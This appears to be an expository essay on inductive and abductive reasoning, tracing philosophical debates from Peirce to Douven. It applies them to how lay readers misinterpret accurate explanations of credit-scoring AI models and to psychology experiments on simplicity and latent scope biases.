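# Abductive and inductive reasoning, and why people misread accurate explanations of AI models

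## Induction, abduction and explanations of AI models

Induction and abduction are two forms of reasoning whose conclusions go beyond their evidence. People reason by induction when they generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones, and by abduction when they infer what would best account for an observation. Both matter to explainable AI, the research field that develops ways of telling people why a model produced an output, because people have to draw their own conclusions from explanations. Often the explanations do not support those conclusions. For example, a bank customer can read an accurate explanation of why a model turned her down and still misunderstand what to do about it.

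### Rule, case and result

In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis*, published in Popular Science Monthly in August 1878, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to compare the forms of inference. He built each form from the same three statements: a rule about the bag, a case that falls under the rule, and a result. Any two can serve as premises for the third.

| Inference | Premises | Conclusion |
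|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Case: this handful came from the bag. | Result: the handful is white. |
| Induction | Case: this handful came from the bag. Result: the handful is white. | Rule: every bean in the bag is white. |
| Hypothesis (abduction) | Rule: every bean in this bag is white. Result: the handful is white. | Case: the handful came from the bag. |

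If the premises of the deduction are true, its conclusion must be true. Induction and abduction don't guarantee this. The bag may hold black beans that were not in the handful, and a white handful may have come from somewhere else. In Peirce's example of abduction, a man enters a room containing several bags, sees a handful of white beans on the table, and after some searching finds one bag that holds only white beans. He guesses that the handful came from that bag. This is a fair guess, but any bag he did not open might also hold only white beans.

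The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Abduction* (2011) separates the two risky inferences, induction and abduction, by what they appeal to. Induction appeals only to observed frequencies or statistics. Abduction may use statistics too, but it also relies, explicitly or implicitly, on the idea that the conclusion would explain the evidence. (Some philosophers treat induction as a special type of abduction.) In 1878 Peirce used "hypothesis" for adopting a supposition, at least as a fair guess, because it would explain some curious fact. In his later work he used "abduction" for the step of coming up with hypotheses worth testing. *Supplement to Abduction* (Douven, 2025) notes that Peirce's writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. Most recent writers, however, use "abduction" for inference to the best explanation, a way of deciding which hypothesis to believe. This modern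 sense is the one that matters for people who read explanations of AI models.

### Two conclusions from one set of refusals

Suppose a loan officer reviews fifty of a scoring model's decisions on applicants from one district and counts forty refusals. She may conclude that the model refuses most applicants from this district. Her conclusion is an induction because it takes what she has observed, refusals, and generalizes to more of the same in files she has not opened.

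Or she may conclude that the model is using district as a stand-in for income. No file states this, but she believes it because it would make forty refusals in fifty unsurprising. Peirce made the same distinction between induction, in which we infer more facts like those already observed, and hypothesis, in which we suppose something of a different kind, often something that nobody could observe directly.

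The two conclusions can fail in different ways. An induction needs a representative sample. If the officer drew her fifty files at random from a large pile, the refusal rate for the whole pile is probably between 67 and 89 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval), so she can safely conclude that most of the applications were refused. If the files came from the complaints desk, she can conclude very little from the count, even with a thousand files, because people who get their loans rarely complain.

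Abduction can go wrong in more places. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer to explainable AI, describes it as four steps: observe something, generate hypotheses about it, judge how plausible they are, and select the best. The officer can only select a hypothesis she has thought of. Perhaps people in the district have more late payments, and the model responds to those without using the address. Or a data fault may leave one field blank for every postcode in the area. If income was the only hypothesis that occurred to her, she will select it because she has no others to compare it with. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called this believing "the best of a bad lot". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, inferring the best explanation you have thought of is reliable only if the best explanation of all is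 usually among those you have thought of, and there is little reason to assume that it is.

The officer also needs a reason to rank the candidate explanations. Philosophers usually point to simplicity, generality and fit with well-established theories, though according to the encyclopedia entry none of these virtues is well understood. She can get a better reason from a test, by submitting the same application twice with different districts. The score should change if the model relies on district and stay the same if it relies only on late payments. Peirce asked for something similar when he required investigators to pose a hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. Even a clear result would leave part of her conclusion open, because a change in the score does not show that district is standing in for income rather than, say, past default rates.

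New information could undermine either conclusion. If she learns that the model never receives an address, the refusals she counted still happened, but the income hypothesis no longer explains them.

### What one applicant sees

A model explanation is information about why a model produced an output or how it behaves. An applicant who receives one has more to work from than the officer, who had only outputs. How much more depends on the kind of explanation.

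Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, work through a single case with three common kinds. They trained a small neural network on data about home-equity loans and presented it to lay people as a system that scores requests for a higher credit-card limit from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more means approval. The network sees six facts about each applicant:

- the percentage of available credit already in use
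- the months since the last application for credit
- the percentage of repayments made on time
- the months since the last late payment
- the percentage of loans with money still owing
- the number of loans held in the past

One applicant, whom the researchers call Alex, scores 31, so the lender declines his request.

A **feature attribution** gives each of the six factors a number, usually drawn as a bar pointing up or down. SHAP, the best-known method and the one Alex's chart uses, compares him with an average applicant and divides the difference between a baseline score and his own among the factors. If the baseline were 55, the six bars would add up to minus 24. Alex can see which factors moved his score most and whether each one counted for or against him, but not what would happen if a factor changed, because the method describes his profile as it stands. If the bar for number of loans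 points down, for example, he cannot tell whether he has had too many loans or too few, and his score might even fall with either more loans or fewer.

A **counterfactual explanation** gives the smallest change to Alex's profile that would have raised his score to 50. This tells him what he could do. If the change involves several factors, he has to change them all together. The listed factors aren't necessarily the ones that mattered most to his score of 31, though readers may assume they are. A factor that lowered the score a lot may be missing because a smaller change to other factors is enough to reach 50. The explanation also doesn't show what would happen if he made only part of the change or went further.

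An **ICE curve** (individual conditional expectation) plots Alex's score as one factor varies while the other five stay fixed. The curve for his on-time payment rate shows whether raising it would help and by how much. But a factor with a steep curve may contribute little to his present score. If his payment rate is close to the average applicant's, it may account for little of the gap between their scores, even though changing it would shift his score a good deal.

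| Question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | ICE curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which factors had the biggest impact on the score of 31? | Yes | No | No |
| Did the current value of a factor raise or lower the score? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the score rise or fall if a factor increased? | No | No | Yes |
| What could Alex change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes, if one factor is enough |
| Does the same hold for other applicants? | No | No | No |

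The qualification in the table is stricter than the researchers' scoring of the interviews. They accepted that people could answer the question about reaching 50 by adding up the effects in several ICE curves, but this is reliable only if the factors do not interact. Each curve keeps the other five factors fixed, and in a neural network a better payment record may help someone with few debts more than someone with many. When the researchers later put the question to a larger group, they asked about a change to a single factor, which avoids this problem.

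The bottom row has the same answer throughout because all three explanations are local, meaning they concern one output for one person. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general, for example by ranking factors across all applicants. Some models are simple enough to serve as their own global explanation, such as a small decision tree, whose branches anyone can follow for any applicant.

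An explanation's scope is the set of questions it can answer. This depends on how the method works. SHAP compares a prediction with the average, and ICE changes one factor at a time. But the chart shows little of this. A bar chart of Alex's six factors would look much like one that ranked the factors for everybody. A reader makes an out-of-scope inference when they draw a conclusion that the explanation neither states nor supports, and treat it as though the explanation supported it.

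### True statements and false beliefs

An explanation is accurate, or faithful, when what it states is true of the model. Anyone with access to the model can test parts of this without involving a reader, for instance by feeding in Alex's altered profile and checking whether the score reaches 50. Whether a reader understands the explanation correctly is a separate question, and for a long time researchers gave it less attention. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, argue that an explanation's success depends on what the reader takes from it as well as on what it contains. They count an explanation as successful if what the reader comes to believe about the model is not contradicted by its behaviour in further cases. In their view, accuracy helps but is not strictly necessary.

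A reader can understand every statement in an accurate explanation and still end up believing something false about the model. One participant interviewed for Xuan and colleagues' *Explanation Navigator* looked at Alex's feature attribution and correctly picked out three factors that had counted against him, but then concluded, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". The chart doesn't support that conclusion, because a factor can also count against someone when its value is too high. For a factor like the share of credit already in use, the right advice could be to lower it.

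The explanations at issue here are informative and correct, and readers make mistakes only when their conclusions go beyond the information given. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these explanations from two other kinds. Lakkaraju and Bastani deliberately built explanations that misrepresented a model to hide its unfairness, so a person who understood one perfectly would still think the model fair. Other researchers have used "placebic" explanations, which contain no useful information, to test whether people will trust a system anyway.

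With a complicated model, it can be hard to tell whether a person misread the explanation or the explanation distorted the model. To separate these problems, Xuan and colleagues' 2023 study used only logistic regression and decision trees, which are transparent enough for the explanations to come directly from their workings. Any false belief therefore had to come from how people read the explanations. The explanation of Alex's neural network might be distorted, but the participant's inference from "this counted against him" to "he needs more of it" would be just as unsupported if every bar were exactly right.

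The same study distinguishes explicated information, which an explanation conveys, from unspecified information, which the explanation was never designed to convey but readers may think they find in it. In the study's example, someone takes a counterfactual explanation as a guide to which features matter most. The study notes that accuracy can make this worse, because an explanation that deserves trust is more likely to convince readers, who may then extend that trust to what they supplied themselves.

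There are three main accounts of where that supplied part comes from. The first is that readers reason by abduction, filling gaps in the explanation with whatever assumption makes the best sense of what they have been shown. The second is that readers overgeneralise, extending what is true of one applicant, or of one value of a factor, to applicants and values that the explanation does not cover. The third is that the explanations themselves fit more than one answer to the reader's question, so readers who settle on one have to add something of their own.

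## How philosophers relate abduction to induction

Readers who fill gaps by abduction seem to make a different mistake from readers who overgeneralise, but that depends on how far abduction differs from induction, and philosophers disagree about this. Peirce came to see abduction and induction as successive stages of an inquiry. Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that every good induction is a kind of abduction, while Richard Fumerton argued in 1980 that abduction is a kind of induction. Bas van Fraassen doubted that abduction gives anyone a reason to believe its conclusion.

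### Peirce's later schema

In 1878 Peirce had built induction and hypothesis from the same three statements about a bag of beans. Later he gave abduction a form of its own:

1. We observe a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

*Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) applies the schema to a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier held that a burning substance combines with oxygen. If he was right, nothing should burn without air, so there is reason to suspect that he was right. But an older theory also explains the result. It held that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, and a vacuum contains no air to receive it. The schema therefore gives us reason to suspect that each theory is true, although they contradict each other, so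 we can't use it to choose between them.

In Peirce's later account, we form a hypothesis by abduction, deduce what else we should observe if it is true, and judge it by induction, checking how many of those predictions hold. A chemist who suspects that burning metal combines with oxygen can deduce that the metal should gain weight, and then weigh it. "Induction" here includes testing hypotheses as well as generalising from a handful of beans to the whole bag. In the manuscript of *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903), Peirce wrote that what he had once called verification "is precisely Induction".

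Peirce also claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected that the hypothesis, A, already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it before the inference starts. Frankfurt considered whether abduction might instead be a filter that selects hypotheses worth testing. He rejected this too, because there may be infinitely many hypotheses that would account for a given fact, and the filter would let them all through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* suggests, however, that only a handful of those hypotheses might explain the fact satisfactorily, and that this may be what Peirce meant by making the fact a matter of course.

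On any of these readings, passing only makes a hypothesis worth testing. Peirce thought of abduction as guessing that relies on instinct, and *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation* notes that he held it provides no grounds for belief. This is the main reason scholars distinguish it from inference to the best explanation, which ends in belief. The difference affects what people do next, because a chemist who only suspects that Lavoisier was right will weigh the metal to check, while one who has already inferred it may not.

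### Harman's case for explanation

*The Inference to the Best Explanation* (Harman, 1965) gave the modern inference its name. Harman describes it as concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. A detective does this when he decides that the butler must be guilty, and so does a scientist who infers from experimental data that atoms exist. Harman also made the more ambitious claim that we don't need enumerative induction (the step from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs") as a separate form of inference.

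Even when every A so far has been a B, inferring that all As are Bs is sometimes justified and sometimes not. Harman thought that inductive logicians had no satisfying account of the difference. He proposed that we may generalise when "all As are Bs" is a better hypothesis, given everything we know, than its rivals, such as the hypothesis that somebody has rigged the sample. If we take white beans from the top of a bag, for instance, we have to ask whether someone might have put the white ones there. Taking more beans from the top won't answer this, but knowing who filled the bag might.

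Predictions about a single new case fit Harman's account less easily, because the next bean being white would not explain why the earlier ones were white. Dellsén proposes inferring the generalisation first. "Every bean in the bag is white" explains why the handful was white, and it follows by deduction that the next bean is white.

Harman's other argument is about knowledge. Suppose someone looks up a fact in an authoritative reference book, and a misprint has turned a false sentence into a true one. The reader has a true belief and good reason to hold it, but we wouldn't say that she knows the fact. Harman argues that this is because her inference relies on a false intermediate conclusion, that the sentence is there because an expert believed it. If we describe her inference as an induction from how often such books have been right before, we leave out that intermediate conclusion, and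 it is hard to explain why the misprint matters. Harman finds the same structure when we see someone snatch his hand from a hot stove and conclude that he is in pain. We know that he is in pain only if pain made his hand move.

The misprint shows that a single correlation between print and truth leaves something out, but it is less clear that only explanation can supply what is missing. A defender of induction could use two correlations: most sentences in such books express what an expert believed, and most of what experts believe about their subject is true. The misprint would then make the conclusion drawn from the first correlation false, just as it does in Harman's version. Harman thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who said induction could cover his examples, and that it would be heaviest for atoms, which nobody had seen. He did not claim to have proved that induction never could.

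### Fumerton's footprints

*Induction and Reasoning to the Best Explanation* (Fumerton, 1980) begins with footprints on a beach. If a man had walked there recently, there would be such footprints, so we conclude that a man walked there. But there would also be such footprints if Jimmy Carter had walked there, or a cow wearing shoes. All three arguments have true premises and the same form, yet in ordinary circumstances we accept only the one about a man.

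Fumerton argues that we are relying on the unstated premise that people have made the vast majority of the footprints we know about. We have no such premise about Carter or cows in shoes. Stating the premise about people gives us an ordinary induction: footprints have nearly always followed a person's presence, here are some footprints, so a person was here. The argument about Carter can become a good one if we learn that he was the only person who could have reached the beach. We then infer by induction that a person walked there and deduce that it was Carter. Fumerton calls this combination indirect inductive reasoning.

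Defenders of inference to the best explanation can reply that we reject the cow explanation because it is a worse one. Paul Thagard proposed three criteria for comparing explanations: how many kinds of fact a theory explains, how few special assumptions it needs to explain them, and how closely it resembles explanations we already accept. Fumerton agrees that it would be nice if a theory with these features were true, but argues that we need to know whether the features make it more likely to be true. If experience has taught us that they do, using them is one more induction. If it hasn't, we would have to know this without any evidence, which Fumerton finds implausible.

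He does allow that simplicity sometimes has a purely deductive justification. Suppose two incompatible theories are equally probable, and new evidence forces the supporters of one to add an assumption that might be false. If nothing else changes, the enlarged theory is less probable than its rival because it has another way to be wrong.

Fumerton's argument works well for footprints because we have all seen people make them, but it is harder to apply to things we can't observe. Francis Bacon officially held that science generalises from observed correlations, yet he also thought that heat is the motion of parts of a body too small to see. Dellsén points out that Bacon had no correlation to generalise from, since nobody had observed hot bodies together with their moving parts. Fumerton suggests that the properties that define an unobservable thing may be ones we have observed in other things,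 which would allow an indirect induction. Where no induction is available, he says, perhaps we should stop believing in the thing or treat it as a convenient fiction. He admits that he only suspects that scientists have the inductive evidence they need. His reduction is therefore convincing for familiar causes like feet, but for atoms it depends on evidence he does not supply.

Harman and Fumerton both hold that good inferences depend heavily on what the reasoner already knows, such as who filled the bag or what usually makes footprints. Norton (2016), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, goes further and argues that neither form of inference is a universal schema, and that each good instance rests on background facts about its own subject. If he is right, it matters much less which form reduces to the other.

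### Likely and lovely explanations

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the most influential treatment since Harman's paper, Peter Lipton distinguishes two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would give us the most understanding if it were true. One of his examples is the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive power", which is very likely to be true but explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory can make sense of many odd facts at once and still be very improbable.

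Lipton needed the distinction because advice to infer the likeliest explanation would give people almost no guidance, since they are already trying to find out which explanation is likeliest. Advice to infer the loveliest gives them some guidance, because they can often judge how much a hypothesis would help them understand before they know whether it is true. But it is good advice only if lovely explanations also tend to be likely.

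Dellsén doubts that loveliness is the right standard, and uses an example from Elliott (2021) about why we can see very distant stars. Most scientists would say the universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so the light has had time to reach us. A creationist might say the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to travel much faster. Elliott argues that each hypothesis, if true, would make the starlight equally comprehensible, although one is far more plausible than the other. They differ in how well they fit the rest of our knowledge, and the creationist has to make a special adjustment to the speed of light. A defender of Lipton could reply that the creationist leaves us wondering why light slowed down, and so gives us less understanding. This is hard to settle because Lipton said little about how to measure understanding. Most philosophers have kept to a list of virtues, as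 Harman did.

### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen objects that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot. This objection would apply even if we could rank explanations perfectly. In the nineteenth century, Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a mechanism of heredity, and all three were wrong. The chromosome theory, which arguably explains heredity better than any of their theories, did not appear until the early twentieth century, so a biologist in the 1890s who ranked the existing theories perfectly would still have chosen a false one.

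Lipton replied that anyone who can rank hypotheses reliably must already tend to think of the true one, which is the privilege van Fraassen doubted. Scientists use background theories to rank new ones. If the rankings are reliable, those background theories must be mostly true, and scientists had to think of them in the first place. On this view, van Fraassen can't consistently grant that scientists are good at choosing between theories and deny that they are good at coming up with true ones.

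Dellsén answers that a ranking can be reliable relative to false background theories, much as a logician can reason perfectly from false premises. When Alfred Wegener proposed in the early twentieth century that continents drift, geologists preferred the theory that they stay put, partly because the geophysics of the time seemed to rule out such rapid movement. Given what they believed, this was the right ranking. By the late 1950s the geophysics had changed, and the ranking changed with it. Good judgement about the available theories therefore did not guarantee that the background theories were true, so it can't establish the privilege that Lipton needs.

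Another reply is to add "none of the above" to the list, so that one of the hypotheses must be true. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this added hypothesis can hardly compete as an explanation. For example, if the candidates are Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, the added hypothesis is that both are false, which yields no definite predictions.

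Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed a stricter rule, which requires the best explanation to also be good enough in its own right. But it is hard to say how good an explanation must be. Scientists presumably thought many theories were good enough when they accepted them, and later rejected them for better ones.

A weaker conclusion is safer. Theo Kuipers proposes inferring only that the best available hypothesis is closer to the truth than its available rivals. Dellsén would often conclude only that it is more probable than those rivals, which is reason enough to work on it first. These conclusions avoid van Fraassen's objection, but they give up a lot. Governments that cut emissions, for example, rely on human activity actually being a cause of global warming, not just on this being the best available theory.

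For cases like that, Dellsén describes a slower process he calls explanatory consolidation. As evidence for the hypothesis accumulates, it becomes harder to believe that another hypothesis could explain all of it equally well. Meanwhile, people try to think of better explanations and fail. Each failure is some evidence that no better explanation exists, though presumably only if they tried seriously.

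When several good explanations remain, Dellsén recommends inferring only what they have in common. Biologists have proposed that life began with RNA, or with one of three other nucleic acids, PNA, TNA and GNA. The RNA hypothesis is arguably the best, but it has so many plausible rivals that it would be rash to believe it. All four hypotheses imply that life began with some nucleic acid, and Dellsén thinks we can be more confident of that. This shared conclusion could still be wrong if the true explanation is one nobody has thought of, but it doesn't depend on choosing correctly among the four.

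### Extra credit for explaining

Van Fraassen considered whether abduction might work better as a way of adjusting probabilities. Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities, have a standard rule for learning from evidence. When you learn E, your new probability for a hypothesis H should be the probability you previously gave H on the supposition that E is true. Van Fraassen assumed that explanation makes a difference only if the hypothesis that best explains E gets a higher probability than this rule gives it. He then argued that anyone who raises probabilities in this way will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money.

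For example, suppose a doctor thinks there is an even chance that a child's knee will swell overnight. If it does, she thinks, the probability of a torn ligament is 60 per cent. But she also gives ten extra percentage points to whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, so if she sees swelling she will move to 70 per cent. A bookmaker who knows this can exploit her:

- In the evening he buys a ticket from her for £60. She must pay him £100 if the ligament is torn, but if the knee doesn't swell they cancel the sale and she returns his money.
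- He also makes an even bet with her, in which she wins £5 if the knee swells and loses £5 if it doesn't.
- If the knee swells, he sells the ticket back to her in the morning for £70, which she now considers a fair price.

If the knee swells, she loses £10 on the ticket and wins £5 on the bet. If it doesn't, she just loses the £5. Either way she ends up £5 poorer, although she thought each transaction fair when she agreed to it. Van Fraassen took this to show that her beliefs are incoherent over time.

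Many philosophers accept this argument but deny that explanation needs a bonus. They think explanation has already affected the two probabilities that go into the standard rule. The prior is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Samir Okasha gives the example of a doctor deciding whether a child has torn a ligament or pulled a muscle. She considers the torn ligament the better explanation because children often tear ligaments and rarely pull muscles, which gives it a higher prior, and because the symptoms are just what a torn ligament would produce, which gives it a higher likelihood.

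Here is the calculation with invented numbers. The standard rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by their sum, 0.32. The last column shows a different rule that Igor Douven has defended.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Standard rule | Douven's rule (bonus of 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn ligament | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Pulled muscle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
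| Anything else | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

The doctor can compare the two injuries without filling in the bottom row. A torn ligament is twelve times as probable as a pulled muscle, since 0.24 is twelve times 0.02. But she can't say how probable a torn ligament is without estimating how well everything she hasn't considered would explain the symptoms. If the likelihood in the bottom row were 0.9 instead of 0.1, the probability of a torn ligament under the standard rule would fall from 75 to 30 per cent, though it would still be twelve times as probable as a pulled muscle. This is the bad lot problem again, and it is why Dellsén thinks ordinary inference to the best explanation is reliable only for comparisons.

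Some explanatory virtues seem to raise probabilities in this way without any special rule. Darwin's theory of natural selection explained why species differ across oceans, and also why a human hand resembles a bat's wing. The hypothesis that God made each species for its own region explains only the geography. If the two start out equally probable and account for the geography equally well, Darwin's theory ends up more probable, because common ancestry leads us to expect the resemblance between hand and wing and separate creation doesn't.

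Van Fraassen could accept this arithmetic and still deny that anyone has to start with those probabilities. The laws of probability allow someone to think the resemblance just as likely under separate creation. Other explanatory virtues, such as simplicity, are even more doubtful guides to truth. The biologist Francis Crick warned that a preference for simplicity, though useful in physics, could be dangerous in biology. Dellsén concedes a good deal to Fumerton by concluding that simplicity is a guide to truth only in some fields, and that we have to learn from experience which ones.

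Douven rejects the assumption that a bonus must be irrational. His rule adds a bonus to the product for the best explanation before dividing by the new total:

new probability of H = (prior × likelihood + bonus) ÷ (sum of all the products + bonus)

Only the best explanation gets the bonus in its numerator. In the doctor's case, 0.24 becomes 0.34 and the total becomes 0.42, so the probability of a torn ligament rises to 81 per cent. The probabilities of the other hypotheses fall in proportion.

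Douven compared the two rules in computer simulations in which agents tried to discover a coin's bias by tossing it. The candidate hypotheses could be biases of 0 per cent, 10 per cent and so on, and the best explanation was whichever came closest to the observed frequency of heads. After 681 heads in 1,000 tosses, for example, the bonus would go to 70 per cent. Agents using Douven's rule tended to assign the true bias a high probability, above 0.9 or 0.99, much faster than agents using the standard rule, but they also gave high probabilities to false hypotheses more often.

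Douven argues that speed can be worth the risk, and that a guaranteed loss to a bookmaker matters little when almost nobody ever meets such a bookmaker. He also argues that whether a rule for changing beliefs is coherent depends on the decision rules used with it. For example, a doctor who expected to raise her estimate in the morning might refuse to sell the ticket for £60 the night before. Richard Pettigrew has raised an objection that doesn't involve bets. He argues that, judged by their own probabilities, people should expect the standard rule to give them the most accurate beliefs.

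The simulations show that a bonus can help in some circumstances, which refutes the idea that it could never be worth having. They don't show that it would help with most explanations. Judging which theory of heredity explains best is much harder than judging which bias best fits a run of tosses. A mistaken agent in the simulation can also correct itself by tossing the coin again, but a scientist may need years to get new evidence. The debate is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Douven himself wrote and revised in June 2025, cites similar results on economic models from De Pretis, Glielmo and Landes (2025).

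### Which hypotheses compete

We can choose the wrong explanation even when the right one is on our list of hypotheses, because the choice can depend on how the list divides the possibilities. Birds and many insects can fly, either because they share an ancestor that flew or because flight evolved separately in each group. The common ancestor looks like the better explanation, because flight would then have had to evolve only once. But suppose we divide each hypothesis in two, according to whether similar evolutionary pressures favoured flight in both groups. On the same evidence, the best explanation may now be that flight evolved separately under similar pressures, since those pressures would lead us to expect flight in both groups. Biologists accept this explanation.

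Dellsén uses this case to illustrate Nevin Climenhaga's point that inference to the best explanation can lead to contradictory conclusions from the same evidence. He suggests using the more detailed list. That helps here, but it doesn't tell us what belongs on a list. Harman came to see this as an unsolved problem for his own theory. In *Competition for Evidential Support*, he writes that we can't accept a hypothesis as the best explanation without knowing which others compete with it, and that the principles for deciding this are obscure. Competing hypotheses don't have to contradict each other.

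In all of these theories, abduction still depends on the list of hypotheses the reasoner considers. For Harman, someone who generalises from a sample must have compared the generalisation with the possibility that the sample was rigged. For Fumerton, someone who deduces that Carter left the footprints must have ruled out everybody else. A Bayesian doctor must leave some probability for injuries she hasn't thought of, and Douven's bonus can go only to a hypothesis somebody has proposed. To judge an abduction, we need to know which alternatives the reasoner considered as well as why they chose one of them.

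## How people choose between explanations

Psychologists have studied which explanations people prefer by asking them to choose from short lists. Many of the experiments use invented diseases or magic spells, so that participants can't rely on what they already know and researchers can calculate how probable each explanation is. Participants do consider probability, but they also favour certain kinds of explanation even when those are no more probable than the others.

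### One disease or two

In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease causes only the sore minttels, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. Treda could therefore have Tritchet's syndrome alone or the other two diseases together. When students did not know how common the diseases were, 96 per cent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation.

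Choosing one disease over two is reasonable if each disease affects 50 aliens in a population of 750 and having one doesn't change the chance of having another. Only about three aliens will then have both Morad's disease and a Humel infection. Lombrozo told 144 other students how common each disease was, to see whether they would choose one disease even when two were more probable. Each student got one set of numbers. In a further experiment, 108 students saw no numbers but were briefly shown test results for 75 aliens per disease on a screen, in the same proportions as the numbers in the previous experiment.

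| Aliens with the single disease (of 750) | Aliens expected to have both other diseases | Chose the single disease after reading numbers | Chose the single disease after watching cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 94% | 96% |
| 50 | 56 | 89% | 59% |
| 50 | 100 | 67% | 56% |
| 50 | 504 | 39% | 41% |

Even when the pair was ten times as probable, about two in five students chose the single disease. Lombrozo estimated that the students who read numbers chose, as a group, as though one disease started out about four times as probable as two. Someone who starts with that belief and then learns that the pair is twice as common should still favour the single disease two to one. That is a probability of 67 per cent, the same as the share of students who chose it. But each student made only one choice, so we can't tell from the estimate whether most of them leaned moderately towards simplicity or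 some of them ignored the numbers altogether.

Poor arithmetic does not seem to be the reason. Lombrozo gave the students a separate problem that required the same kind of multiplication, and 69 per cent solved it, but they had chosen much the same explanations as the students who didn't. Most people did choose the pair when she did the multiplication for them. In her last experiment, 50 aliens had the single disease and about 73 had both of the others. When she told students the second figure, 17 per cent chose the single disease, compared with 61 per cent of the earlier students who had to work it out. Asking for the most "likely" explanation instead of the most "satisfying" had a weaker effect, if any, and 46 per cent still chose the single disease.

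People therefore seem to use simplicity as a substitute for a probability they don't have. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) suggest that people may do this because they assume diseases are rare, so one disease is generally more likely than two. The preference also depends on the problem. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment in which 544 adults strongly preferred one cause to two when there were two independent effects to explain, as in Treda's case. Their preference was only modest when there was one effect, and with a third arrangement of causes they preferred the more complex explanation.

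The students' choices may also have affected their memories. After watching the test results and choosing an explanation, they estimated how common each disease was. The true figure for the single disease was about 7 per cent. When the pair was twice as probable, students who had chosen the pair put the single disease at 8 per cent on average, and those who had chosen the single disease put it at 19 per cent. When the pair was ten times as probable, the averages were 10 and 29 per cent. Lombrozo thinks students overestimated the disease because they had already committed to it as the explanation. But she didn't vary the order of the questions, so some students may have misjudged the frequency first and chosen accordingly. If she is right, an abduction can distort the estimates of frequency that people later use for induction.

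### Predictions nobody has checked

An explanation often predicts things nobody has looked for yet. Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, tested how this affects people's choices by asking them which spell had struck a wizard named Daryl. One spell, Delimenta, causes lumps and spots. Another, Homorula, causes lumps, spots and bumps. Daryl has lumps, but nobody knows whether he has spots or bumps.

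If both spells are equally common and always produce all their symptoms, Daryl's lumps are no evidence for one over the other. But when 30 people wrote down the most satisfying explanation for problems like this, they named the spell with fewer symptoms 72 per cent of the time and the spell with more symptoms 7 per cent of the time. An explanation's latent scope is the number of unobserved effects it could account for, and the researchers call the preference for explanations with a smaller latent scope the latent scope bias. They then told 26 other people that the spells were equally common and always had their effects, and asked them to pick one. These participants chose the spell with fewer symptoms 80 per cent of the time.

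The researchers found a similar preference with more ordinary events. For example, they told 37 people that George had dyed his hair black and then shaved his head. The participants could choose a narrow explanation (he disliked the colour or had found lice) or a broader one (he was having a mid-life crisis or joining a fraternity). Across ten such events, they chose a narrow explanation 64 per cent of the time. This result is weaker evidence of a bias because, as the researchers acknowledge, the narrow explanations may have been more probable.

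Johnson, Rajeev-Kumar and Keil proposed in 2016 that people guess what the missing evidence would show. Here, people would reason that Daryl probably doesn't have bumps because most people don't, and so the spell probably wasn't Homorula. This is a mistake because we know that one of the two spells struck Daryl. There is an even chance that it was Homorula, and therefore an even chance that he has bumps, however rare they are among other people.

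In other cases it makes sense to guess that unobserved evidence is absent. Stephan (2023), in *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning*, discusses an earlier puzzle about a tribe in which half the members are hunters, who carry spears, and half are fishermen, who carry spears and nets. You meet a man with a spear but don't know whether he has a net. Anyone close enough to see the spear would probably have noticed a net, so it is sensible to guess he is a hunter. In six experiments with 2,200 people, Stephan found that the bias was weak at best when people could answer that both explanations were equally likely, and that only a fraction of them made a real error of reasoning. But his results did not all fit his account. When people had to choose one answer, they favoured the narrower explanation just as strongly if the missing feature was a gold molar, which is easy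 to overlook.

In reply, *The latent scope bias* (Khemlani, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 studies, including Stephan's, and found that the overwhelming majority had shown the preference. It also reported two new studies in which people could type any answer, including that they couldn't tell. Of 187 participants, 127 showed the preference, so it probably doesn't come only from forcing people to choose. But the new studies gave no reason why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so participants may still have assumed that somebody would have noticed the symptoms if they were present. In a supplementary experiment, Stephan told some people that coffee had spilled on the lab results, and found a significant preference only among those who weren't told this. Several older studies, however, found the preference even when they gave a reason. People do tend to prefer the narrower explanation,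 but it is still unclear how often this is a mistake.

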